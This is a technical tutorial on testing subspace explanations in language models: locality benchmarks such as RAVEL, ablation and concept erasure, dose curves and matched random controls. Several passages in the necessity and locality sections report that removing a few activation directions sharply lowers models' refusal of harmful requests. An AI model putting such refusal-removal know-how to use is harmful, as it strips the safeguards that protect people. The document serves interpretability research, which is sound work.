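The problem that Makelov, Lange and Nanda identified remains when we use gradients. In the three-number network, the gradient correctly predicts that transplanting along (1, 1, 0)/√2 will raise the output by 4, because the second number has a weight of 2. We have to look at the activations, where the second number is always zero, to learn that the network never uses that weight.

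## Locality tests: leaving other behaviour unchanged

A whole-state transplant overwrites everything in the state, so it can pass a transplantation test and still change unrelated outputs, as in the three-number example. A subspace can have the same fault less obviously. If a direction turns "Paris" into "Tokyo" for every purpose, transplanting it will change the model's answer about which country Paris is in. A researcher who asks only about countries will wrongly conclude that the direction represents the country.

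In a locality test, the tester lists in advance which outputs should change and which should stay the same, then measures both. A tester who writes the list of outputs that should stay the same after seeing the results can leave out any that the transplant damaged.

### RAVEL: one entity with several attributes

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark based on this idea. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with four to six attributes. A city's attributes are its country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. Huang and colleagues kept only the entities and question templates on which their model, Llama2-7B, did best (97.1% correct for cities), so the transplant causes most of the wrong answers that follow it.

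The base prompt asks for one attribute of one entity, as in "Paris is in the continent of". The source prompt may simply mention another entity, as in "Tokyo is a large city". The transplant takes place at the last token of the entity's name. For a subspace that supposedly holds attribute A, there are three scores:

- Cause(A) is the fraction of prompts about A on which the model gives the source entity's value.
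- Iso(A) is the fraction of prompts about another attribute on which the model still gives the base entity's value, averaged over the other attributes.
- Disentangle(A) = ½(Cause(A) + Iso(A)).

Suppose we test a candidate subspace for the country, with Paris as the base, Tokyo as the source and only three attributes. These are the model's answers about Paris, with made-up results for the candidate:

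| | No transplant | Whole state | Candidate subspace | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | France | Japan | Japan | Japan |
| Continent | Europe | Asia | Asia | Europe |
| Language | French | Japanese | French | French |
| Cause | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Iso | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Disentangle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

Transplanting the whole state gives a Disentangle score no better than leaving the activations unchanged. This holds in general because the transplant is the same whichever attribute we are testing. For each attribute A, let c be the fraction of prompts on which the model gives the source's value, and s the fraction on which it gives the base's value. If the two entities differ in A, no answer can match both, so c + s is at most 1. Averaged over all attributes, Cause is the mean of c and Iso is the mean of s, so the average Disentangle score is at most 50%. Only pairs with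 a value in common, such as two European cities, can raise it above that. The whole-state transplant fails for the same reason on the city tasks that Mueller and colleagues reuse in MIB.

### Scores by method

Huang and colleagues report these average Disentangle scores, in percent, on entities and on question templates that they held out from training:

| Method | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
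| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Whole-state transplant | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask over single neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task mask | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The adversarial probe is optimised to find the subspace whose removal makes an attribute hardest to decode. The multi-task methods add a loss term for every attribute that should stay the same, so they are trained directly on what the benchmark measures.

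Without any intervention, the model answers about 95% of the questions correctly, which gives an Iso score of 95% and a Disentangle score of about 48%. PCA scores below this baseline, and the SAE roughly matches it. Huang and colleagues trained this SAE and chose its features with a linear classifier, so a better SAE or a better choice of features might score higher.

The average can also hide what a method does. These are some of the separate scores for new entities:

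| Target and method | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of a city, DAS | 83.8 | 30.1 | 57.0 |
| Country of a city, multi-task DAS | 65.6 | 82.7 | 74.2 |
| Past tense of a verb, DAS | 92.0 | 11.9 | 52.0 |
| Past tense of a verb, multi-task DAS | 1.2 | 88.4 | 44.8 |

Intervening on the DAS subspace for the country usually changes the country, but it usually changes the other attributes too. Multi-task training prevents most of these unwanted changes but somewhat weakens the intended effect. For the past tense, DAS carries over nearly the whole verb, whereas the multi-task subspace changes almost nothing. These failures are opposite, but the two combined scores differ by only seven points.

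The size of the subspace involves the same trade-off, since larger subspaces generally raise Cause and lower Iso. Multi-task DAS does well with about 4% of the state's dimensions. For most attributes, however, Huang and colleagues got their best scores with 512 or 2,048 of the 4,096 dimensions, so the best-scoring subspaces were hardly low-dimensional.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found another sign of this trade-off by running the RAVEL test from *SAEBench* five times on the same SAE. This version of the test trains an on-or-off mask to choose which features to transplant. The Cause score averaged 0.676 with a standard deviation of 0.019, while the Disentangle score averaged 0.706 with a standard deviation of 0.001. Since Disentangle is the mean of Cause and Iso, when Cause rose from one run to another, Iso must have fallen by nearly the same amount.

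A flexible method can also score well on locality without isolating the target attribute. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a second network that takes a description of an attribute and selects both the token positions and the subspace. With a separate network for each entity type, it reached an average Disentangle score of 84.7% on Llama3-8B, compared with 76.0% for multi-task DAS. But such a network could also detect whether the base prompt asks about the target attribute and intervene only if it does, which would produce high scores on both Cause and Iso. Sun and colleagues prevented this by hiding the base prompt's attribute information from the network.

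### A language subspace that seemed to improve reasoning

Answers in RAVEL are usually a word or a number, whereas *Beyond Accuracy* applies a locality test to written solutions to mathematics problems. Zhao and colleagues had earlier treated language-specific content in a model's middle layers as interference with reasoning shared across all languages, so removing it should help the model reason.

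The study estimates the language subspace from 7,500 competition problems in eleven languages. One construction averages the activations for each language and takes the main directions in which the eleven averages differ. Another uses differences between translations of the same problem. With perpendicular unit directions U, the basic edit is

h′ = h − λUUᵀh

where λ is positive in layers 10 to 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, which weakens the language content, and negative in layers 20 to 27, which strengthens it again before the output. The researchers tested 37 configurations with different constructions, ranks, strengths and removal formulas on 250 school-level problems in each of the eleven languages.

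The output that should stay unchanged is the language of the response. The study therefore reports joint accuracy, the percentage of responses that are both correct and in the problem's language:

| Intervention | Correct | In the problem's language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80 | 99.82 | 62.62 |
| Rank 10, half strength | 65.75 | 80.58 | 53.82 |
| Rank 1, full strength | 64.47 | 99.31 | 64.22 |

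The rank-10 edit gave the highest accuracy of all 37 configurations, almost three points above the unedited model. But 11.9% of the edited model's responses were correct answers in the wrong language, compared with 0.2% without the edit. Joint accuracy, which counts only correct answers in the right language, fell by almost nine points.

The two separate percentages don't determine how often a response is both correct and in the right language. With 65.75% of responses correct and 80.58% in the right language, this joint accuracy could be anywhere from 46.3% to 65.75%. RAVEL's combined score has the same weakness because Cause and Iso come from different prompts, so a subspace could change the country for some cities and preserve the language only for others.

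Twelve of the 37 configurations had higher accuracy than the unedited model, but only three had higher joint accuracy. The best of these, the rank-1 edit, gained 1.60 points, or 44 of 2,750 responses. The researchers chose this edit using the same problems they scored it on, so the gain needs to be confirmed on new problems. A limit of 512 tokens per response also complicates the accuracy figures. Without any edit, 78.8% of the Telugu responses and 36.8% of the Bengali ones reached the limit. An edit that moves these responses into English, which needs fewer tokens, could raise accuracy simply by letting the model finish.

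As a control, the researchers left the activations alone and changed the prompt. The problem stayed in its original language, but the eight worked examples and the phrase that introduces the answer were now in English or Chinese. These are the changes in percentage points for two of the models, averaged over the nine other languages:

| Model and prompt language | Correct | In the problem's language | Both |
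|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, English | +1.78 | −64.71 | −40.49 |
| Qwen2.5, Chinese | +3.42 | −95.45 | −58.22 |
| GLM-Z1, English | +6.53 | −76.76 | −55.73 |
| GLM-Z1, Chinese | −0.27 | −72.76 | −52.76 |

Across four models, one tested in two modes, accuracy rose in eight of the ten comparisons and joint accuracy fell in all ten. A gain of two or three points is weak evidence that the subspace had been interfering with reasoning, because a prompt that draws the model towards English or Chinese can produce a similar gain. The prompt experiments allowed longer responses and changed the language far more often, so they don't show that the edit works in the same way.

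The loss of the original language is also avoidable. When the researchers kept the English examples but told GLM-Z1 to answer in the problem's language, 74.62% of its responses were correct and 97.02% were in the right language. With the original prompt, the figures were 70.76% and 94.53%. With another random seed, however, joint accuracy was 72.04% with the instruction and 73.78% with the original prompt. The instruction reliably repairs the damage from the English examples, but it may not improve on the original prompt.

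### What the chosen outputs leave out

RAVEL and joint accuracy score answers as right or wrong, so they miss changes in confidence. Suppose a transplant of the country lowers the probability of "French" from 0.90 to 0.40 and raises "Japanese" from 0.02 to 0.35. "French" is still the most likely answer, so the language counts as unchanged. If we group all other answers as one outcome, its probability rises from 0.08 to 0.25, and the KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.58, a large change.

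Researchers who edit facts in a model's weights have the same problem. To check that other facts stay the same, they commonly measure the fraction of related prompts on which the correct answer remains more likely than the newly inserted one. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) points out that this score can miss a large change in the probability of any other word, and proposes computing the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary.

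Locality tests should also compare the model's output with its earlier output, not with a reference answer. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked an unedited 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model 2,000 questions from a standard editing dataset. Its responses agreed with the reference answers on only about a third of the questions, and even on that third it scored 0.5% on a strict word-for-word measure. A low score after an edit could therefore have nothing to do with the edit. RAVEL largely avoids this problem by keeping questions that the model answers correctly.

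KL divergence covers every possible next token, but only on the prompts the tester has chosen. The choice matters because general benchmarks can miss an edit's side effects. *PatchBench* (2026) studies edits that make a model refuse a harmful request it had previously answered. Such an edit can leave general scores intact and still make the model refuse harmless requests with similar wording. *PatchBench* therefore tests whether the model refuses close variants of the harmful request and still answers similar harmless ones.

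It would help if the geometry of the subspaces showed which outputs are at risk. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, tested this on several categories of refusal, such as harmful requests, copyright and deception. They built a rank-2 subspace for each category and measured the overlap between two subspaces, with perpendicular unit directions A and B, as

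½‖AᵀB‖²

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. Removing one category's subspace often changed the model's tendency to refuse in other categories about as much as in its own. The effects tended to be larger where the overlap was high, but some pairs with high overlap hardly affected each other and some with low overlap did so strongly. The effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the subspace for deceptive requests affected the other categories broadly, while removing the one for harmful requests had a more local effect. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict this difference, and the tester has to measure each effect separately.

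### When a side effect belongs to the mechanism

These refusal categories may all feed into one decision to refuse or comply. If so, an intervention on one category can affect the others through that shared decision, and a correct explanation would include this side effect.

Some of RAVEL's attributes may be linked in the same way. Huang and colleagues found that all five of their supervised methods had difficulty separating country from language and latitude from longitude, even though the methods have different training objectives. Sun and colleagues likewise found that their network produced very similar subspaces for latitude and longitude. This agreement suggests that the link is in the model, although all the methods were trained on cities whose attributes are correlated in the world.

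The first-order formula for a transplant's effect shows what locality demands in such cases. Let w₁ be the gradient of the target output and w₂ the gradient of an output that should not change. Transplanting along a unit direction d changes the outputs by about

(w₁ᵀd)(dᵀΔ) and (w₂ᵀd)(dᵀΔ)

To change the target attribute without changing the other, d must be perpendicular to w₂. If the angle between the gradients is φ, the target's response w₁ᵀd is then at most ‖w₁‖ sin φ. This maximum is half that of the best unrestricted direction when φ is 30°, and zero when φ is 0°. If the model computes both attributes from the same direction, training for locality has to move d away from the direction the model uses.

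One attribute can also imply another. If Paris were in Japan, it would be in Asia, so a model that derives the continent from the country should answer "Asia" after a successful transplant of the country. RAVEL counts this answer as a failure of isolation, but benchmarks for edited facts, such as RippleEdits, would count it as a success because they test whether a change carries over to the facts that follow from it.

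How to interpret a change of continent depends on the claim being tested. It counts against the claim that the subspace holds only the country, unless later layers derive the continent from the country. But if the claim is that the model uses this subspace as its record of the country, it would be more worrying if the continent didn't change. A tester can allow for this by listing in advance a third group of outputs that should change as a consequence of the change in country.

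The choice of source can help distinguish a derived side effect from a copied one. If Tokyo is the source, an answer of "Japanese" could come from the new country or directly from Tokyo's own language. Montreal is a better source because its main language is French, while Canada's is English. If we transplant the country subspace from Montreal into a prompt about the language of Tokyo and the answer stays "Japanese", the subspace is local. An answer of "English" would suggest that the model derived the language from the new country, and "French" would suggest that the subspace carried Montreal's language.

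Locality also depends on the layer. For the country subspace that multi-task DAS found, Iso rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. The model may first represent the city as a whole and separate its attributes only in later layers. In that case, a subspace at layer 8 could fail a locality test even though it correctly describes what the model represents there.

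## Necessity tests: removing the subspace

A subspace can carry a behaviour from one input to another and leave other outputs alone even if the model could manage without it. A necessity test therefore removes the subspace's content, replacing the state h by

h − PPᵀ(h − μ)

where μ is a reference state. Every input then has the same coordinates inside the subspace, those of μ, and the rest of its state stays as it was. A fidelity test does the opposite, keeping the inside and replacing the outside.

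### What replaces the removed content

As in a fidelity test, the reference can be zero, an average or another input's state. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026), a study of how an image network represents number, uses the average, which removes the variation along the subspace without shifting the states as a whole.

Setting the coordinates to zero can change them by a large amount, and Li and Subramani point out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing a component irrelevant to the task can still lower performance, because it can push relevant later components outside their usual range. This can inflate the necessity score.

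Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They pair a true statement with a false one that differs in a single detail. If a is a direction's activation on one statement and m is the midpoint between the pair's two activations, replacing a with v gives a dose of

λ = (v − m)/(a − m)

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. Suppose the activation is 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one:

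| Replacement | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of the two (5) | 0 | 0 |
| The other statement's value | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −5 | 5 |

Zeroing reverses the signal fivefold on the true statement and strengthens it fivefold on the false one, so it doesn't remove the signal from either. Substituting the dataset average is better but not exact, because each pair has its own midpoint. When a pair's two activations are close together, even a small error in the midpoint makes the change large relative to the gap between them.

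Another option is to search for the constant that raises the loss least. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proves that this constant raises the loss no more than zeros, means or values from other randomly chosen inputs do. Any remaining increase in loss is therefore not due to a poor choice of constant.

### Amnesic probing and concept erasure

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) made removal a standard test of whether a model uses what a probe can decode. They studied which grammatical properties BERT's last layer uses to predict words. They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, projects out its directions, and repeats until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common class. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

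They also tried to restore what they had removed by attaching a learned vector for the correct label to each modified state and retraining the layers after it. If accuracy recovers with the labels, the missing property accounts for the drop. The unmodified model's word accuracy was 94% because BERT could see the words it had to predict in this experiment.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal | After restoring labels |
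|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |

A probe could find the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet removing this information did not hurt word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. When they hid the words from BERT, removing it lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, so the information still barely helped prediction at this point.

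The result for syntactic relations is much harder to interpret. The procedure removed all but 30 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing as many random directions did almost as much damage. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back to only 73.8%, whereas adding them to undamaged states raises it to about 97%, so the removal had evidently taken out other information too.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties. Random removal lowered accuracy more than INLP did for both syntactic relations and fine parts of speech, so the test gave no evidence that BERT needs either. They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per class, running from the average of the other classes to the average of that class. Removing only 41 directions for syntactic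 relations lowered accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% for random removal, and restoring the labels raised it to 96.8%. BERT does use syntactic relations, but removing them lowers accuracy by about 15 points instead of 87.

*LEACE* (2023) gives the theory behind such targeted removal. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean state. A removal method therefore only has to make the class means equal, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does so with the smallest possible change to the states. Its formula is

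h − W⁺QW(h − μ)

where μ is the mean state, W rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions, W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and Q projects onto the directions that correlate with the classes after rescaling.

For example, suppose a state's first number is c + s and its second is s, where c is the concept and s is something unrelated, both with mean zero. Ordinary removal sets the first number to zero, which also deletes s from it. LEACE uses the second number to recover s and leaves (s, s), which contains no information about c.

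With 18 part-of-speech classes, LEACE removes 17 dimensions from BERT's states and INLP removes 360. The choice of method also changes the layers at which part of speech seems to matter. INLP does the most damage at layer 6, whereas LEACE has little effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11.

### When the information survives the removal

Many researchers still remove only the one direction a probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this cannot test necessity. Suppose a state holds two copies of a label, (y, y), and the probe reads the first. Removing that direction leaves (0, y). The model's accuracy collapses if it also reads the first copy, but doesn't change if it reads the second. The label is still in the state in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model could do the task without the label.

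The remedy is to train a new probe on the states after the removal. When Jiang did this in small sequence models, the new probes were as accurate as the original ones in every case tested. The tasks included parity, where the model tracks whether it has seen an odd or even number of ones, and tracking a series of permutations. Removing a single direction lowered accuracy on these tasks by at most 4.9%, which made the decoded labels look unimportant. Jiang then used INLP to remove directions until a new probe fell to chance or 100 directions had been removed. In nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, this eliminated 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance, compared with at most 4% for random subspaces of the same size.

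The tenth combination was parity in Mamba, a recurrent architecture. In one training run, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe to chance accuracy, yet the model still solved the task. Either the model did not need the label at that layer, or the label survived in a form that linear probes cannot detect.

After the subspace is removed, the drop in performance of a fixed readout, such as the model's own later layers, measures how much that readout relies on the subspace. Training a new probe after the removal shows whether the information is still available elsewhere. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* also notes that these two tests measure different things.

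### Removing rank step by step

The number of directions removed can change the conclusion. On a bracket-counting task, Jiang removed 32 of the 128 dimensions of a transformer's state and found a loss of 83%, compared with 4% for a random subspace. With 100 dimensions removed, the loss was 93% for the candidate subspace and 59% for a random one. The candidate subspace then seems to stand out much less from a random one, because removing most of the state does damage whichever directions are chosen.

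A dose curve plots the loss against the number of dimensions removed, for both the candidate subspace and random subspaces. *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* (2026) gives one for a robot-control model, where the candidate subspace comes from a probe that distinguishes four basic movements. Removing four dimensions lowered success on new tasks to 30%, compared with 60% for random subspaces. Removing more lowered it only to 27%, so the curve levels off at about four dimensions, as expected for four movements. Success on familiar tasks fell only from 84% to 79%, so the removal did not simply disable the robot.

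Researchers who add directions in order of variance often assume that the first ones matter most. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, tested this assumption on the subspace in which alignment training had changed three models' activations. Removing the top three directions lowered the rate at which the models refused harmful requests from 99% to 0% in Gemma-2-9B, from 96% to 54% in Qwen-2.5-7B, and from 97% to 80% in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing three random directions left the rate at 94% or more in all three models.

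The dose curves for Qwen and Llama differ in shape:

| Directions removed | Qwen | Llama | Llama, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| 1 | 92% | 85% | 97% |
| 3 | 54% | 80% | 94% |
| 5 | 24% | 92% | 93% |
| 10 | 6% | 66% | 96% |
| 20 | 1% | 10% | 87% |
| 50 | 1% | 3% | 95% |

In Llama, removing only the direction with the second-largest variance left the refusal rate almost unchanged at 99%, whereas removing only the first direction lowered it to 84%. The rate also rose when Nakamura removed five directions instead of three. Part of this rise may be noise, since each figure comes from 100 prompts and even the random removals varied by ten points. But the rate clearly fell sharply between ten and twenty directions, and a researcher who had stopped at five would have concluded that this subspace hardly matters in Llama.

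### Single features and a single language direction

Removing a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature means subtracting its activation times its direction from the state. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, did this for features tied to a single word or other token, and measured the change in that token's logit. For comparison, they removed random features of similar activation from the same SAE. They used SAEs from three families, which differ in how they were trained.

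| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant loss | Features whose removal leaves the token's rank similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
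| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

Removing the features lowered the token's logit significantly more than the control did in 178 of 208 layers. But most of these effects were small, so "necessary" is a strong word for them. Only 13% of features for ordinary nouns changed the logit by more than 0.1, compared with 58% of features tied to numbers. A logit change of 0.1 changes a token's odds by about a tenth.

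The damage also depends on depth. In Gemma-2-2B, removing a GemmaScope feature lowered the logit by 0.02 on average in the first quarter of the layers and by 0.26 in the last quarter. Early removals disturbed the layers after them about seven times as much as late removals did. A test that measures only the final output can therefore miss much of what an early feature does.

The last column of the table compares the token's rank before and after the removal, using scores read directly from the state at the same layer. Cho and colleagues interpret a high percentage as local redundancy. No later layer can have compensated at that point, so either the rest of the state already favours the token or the feature contributed little to begin with. LlamaScope has the highest percentages, but Cho and colleagues tested it only on Llama-based models, so the difference could come from the models. The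 two rows for Gemma-3-1B are better evidence that the SAE matters, because the model is the same in both.

A direction can also be unnecessary in most layers but important in one. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, found a direction that separates English from Chinese sentences in Qwen 3.5-2B and removed it by setting the coordinate along it to the mean over both languages. Normally, 89% of the characters the model outputs on Chinese prompts are Chinese. Removing the direction in early and middle layers barely changed this share, but removing it in the last layer lowered the share to 17.6%.

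Srivastav describes the result as a fallback to English and does not conclude that the direction is strictly necessary for language identity. Without a signal along this direction, the model seems to write in its default language. Removing the direction might therefore change little on English prompts, where it would look unnecessary. Srivastav also found that strong steering in late layers often makes the text repetitive, so a fall in the share of Chinese characters could be partly due to damaged output.

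### Backup routes and counterweights

A true explanation can fail a necessity test if the model has another way to produce the behaviour. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in factual recall, where removing one attention layer increases the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation in many later layers of different models, but it was imperfect and noisy.

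Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensation often comes from a later component that was already partly cancelling the removed one. They call such a component a counterweight. Suppose one component adds 5 to the output, and a later component reads it and subtracts 40% of it, so the net contribution is 3. If we remove the first component, the subtraction disappears too, and the output falls by 3 rather than 5. The later component has only stopped subtracting 2, although it can look as if it had added 2 in response to the removal.

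A single removal cannot distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on when the main route fails, so they varied the dose. If E is a later direction's contribution to the answer, a counterweight should follow a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ

with a negative slope γ. They tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on true-or-false questions. In each, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the difference between true and false answers. Of 81 later directions, 68 responded reliably to the dose, 52 of them as counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the response at two others to within about 9% of its range.

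This explains some compensation without any special repair mechanism. But the experiment covers one task, and Ahmad and colleagues selected directions linked to words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights could be quite different elsewhere. It also doesn't rule out true backups. Of the ten attention heads they could test in GPT-2's indirect object circuit, seven followed a line.

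### Removing several routes together

To find a backup, the researcher has to remove both routes at once. Take the earlier outputs, the larger and the smaller of two numbers, along with their sum. If both numbers are 1 and removal sets a number to 0, the losses in output are:

| Output | Remove the first | Remove the second | Remove both | Remove both, then restore the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
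| Larger of the two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Smaller of the two | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the two | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The routes can compensate for each other if the joint loss is greater than the sum of the separate losses, and they depend on each other if it is smaller. Restoration adds a check on sufficiency. In the top row, restoring the first number repairs all the damage, although removing it alone caused none.

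The same information may also be present at several layers. *LEACE* therefore erases part-of-speech information at every layer, a procedure called concept scrubbing. Removal at one layer changes the states that reach the next, so the procedure fits each layer's removal after applying the earlier ones. Concept scrubbing raised LLaMA-7B's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces left it at 0.69.

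For Pythia-12B, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is higher than the 2.66 that would result from predicting each token from its overall frequency. A model that lacked only information about parts of speech should still do better than one that ignores the context, so part of the increase probably comes from general damage. Joint removal makes such damage more likely because it changes the network in so many places.

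### When damage looks like necessity

A false explanation can pass a necessity test because removing the subspace breaks something else the behaviour needs. Suppose a model multiplies two numbers to produce its output, and the second is 1 for every input. Setting the second number to zero makes the output zero, as if that number contained the answer, but setting it to its mean of 1 leaves the output unchanged.

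Removing a random subspace of the same rank controls for some of this damage. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) ran this control for every removal, and in 6 of 42 cases removing the random subspace did as much damage as removing the candidate. But subspaces of equal rank can hold different shares of the state. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges that its candidate subspace held a much larger share than its random one. The greater damage from removing the candidate could therefore come from removing something the model uses heavily, whatever it represents. A better control would match the amount removed as well as the rank.

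Removing a subspace gives more convincing evidence when it damages only the behaviour being studied. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They averaged the model's activations at each character count since the last line break, and six principal components captured 95% of the variation among these averages. Removing the leading components had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. They warn that a subspace may also contain unrelated features, but consider this less likely here because the character count is active on almost every token.

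They then replaced the average for the true character count with the average for a different count, inside the six dimensions only. They used a different count because restoring everything the removal took out would return the state to h and prove nothing. The replacement was enough to change whether the model broke the line, so the count placed in the subspace determines the prediction.

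## Random, shuffled and unrelated subspaces as controls

Removing a random subspace sometimes does as much damage as removing the candidate subspace. In this test and the others, a score means little unless we know how a subspace unrelated to the behaviour would score, so researchers run the same test on matched controls.

A control can only rule out an explanation that would have raised the control's score too. Each type shares different things with the candidate:

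| Control | What it shares with the candidate | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | Rank, layer and position | Changing any k directions here has the effect |
| Random subspace, rescaled | Also the size of the change | Any change this large has the effect |
| Covariance-matched subspace | Rank, site and the way activations vary | Any direction along which activations vary a lot has the effect |
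| Subspace from another task | Rank, site and method | Any task's subspace has the effect |
| Subspace fitted to shuffled labels | Rank, site, method and data | The method finds an effective subspace whatever the labels |
| Subspace from an untrained network | Method, inputs and architecture | The effect does not depend on anything the network learned |

A result can pass one control and fail another. In *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, Quigley (2026) measured how much the neighbourhoods of nearby words overlap in embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. In one type of embedding, the overlap was greater than among random points with the same covariance, so covariance could not explain it. But when Quigley retrained the embeddings on text with the words in random order, 91% of the excess remained. The excess is therefore not evidence that the embeddings had learned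 from the contexts in which words appear.

### Why matching the rank is not enough

Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, each with n dimensions. Transplanting a subspace changes the state by PPᵀΔ. If we average PPᵀ over all random subspaces of rank k, no direction is favoured, so the average must be a multiple of the identity matrix, cI. The trace of PPᵀ is always k and the trace of cI is cn, so c = k/n. Therefore

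average of ‖PPᵀΔ‖² = (k/n)‖Δ‖²

A random 64-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional state captures on average 1.6% of the squared length of the change, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points across draws. For an output that is a weighted sum of the state's components, the average effect is also 1.6% of the whole-state effect.

Suppose a learned subspace of rank 64 captures half of the squared length. Transplanting it then changes the state by a vector 5.7 times as long as transplanting the random subspace does. The random control would therefore fail even if only the size of the change mattered.

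A uniformly random subspace cannot match both the tested subspace's rank and the size of its change while still copying the source run's values. Multiplying the random change by 5.7 would move the coordinates 5.7 times the distance to the source's values, so it would no longer be a transplant. Enlarging the random subspace until it captured half of the change would take about 2,048 dimensions.

The control subspace has to be at the same layer and position as the candidate, because some sites have little influence on the output whichever direction is changed. If replacing the whole activation at layer 10 has no effect on the output, a random subspace at that layer cannot serve as a control for a candidate at layer 30.

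### What counts as a change of the same size

Different ways of matching size can give different results. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, compared two versions of an intervention that used the same SAE features but calculated their activations differently. They rescaled one version to match the other by the total length of the change over all token positions, by its length at each position, or by the KL divergence it caused in the output.

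On 304 subject–verb agreement inputs in Llama-3.1-8B, the effects of the two versions differed by an average of 0.181 logits after matching total length, and by 0.021 after matching KL divergence. The original version made the model prefer the source's answer on 175 inputs. The other version failed to do so on 11 of these when matched by total length, but on none when matched by KL divergence. On 24 gender agreement inputs, matching the length at each position worked best, with a difference of 0.012, compared with 0.047 after matching KL divergence.

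These differences are small, so they matter mainly when the candidate barely beats the control. Matching by KL divergence also uses the output that the experiment scores, so some of the agreement comes from the matching itself. With a random control, the comparison is a narrower test of whether the candidate moves the output more towards the intended answer than a control that disturbs the output equally.

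### Random directions that resemble real activations

Activations vary much more along some directions than along others, and a uniformly random direction ignores this. A covariance-matched direction comes from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations, so it tends to lie where they vary most. If the variances along the principal components are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, such a direction captures about 1/P of the squared difference between two typical states, where

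P = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Quigley uses this quantity, the participation ratio, to check whether a control has reproduced the spread of the data. The ratio equals n when the variance is the same in every direction, and is smaller when a few directions dominate. If 40 of 4,096 directions share 90% of the variance equally and the others share the rest, P is about 49. A covariance-matched direction then captures about 2% of the change, more than 80 times as much as a uniformly random one.

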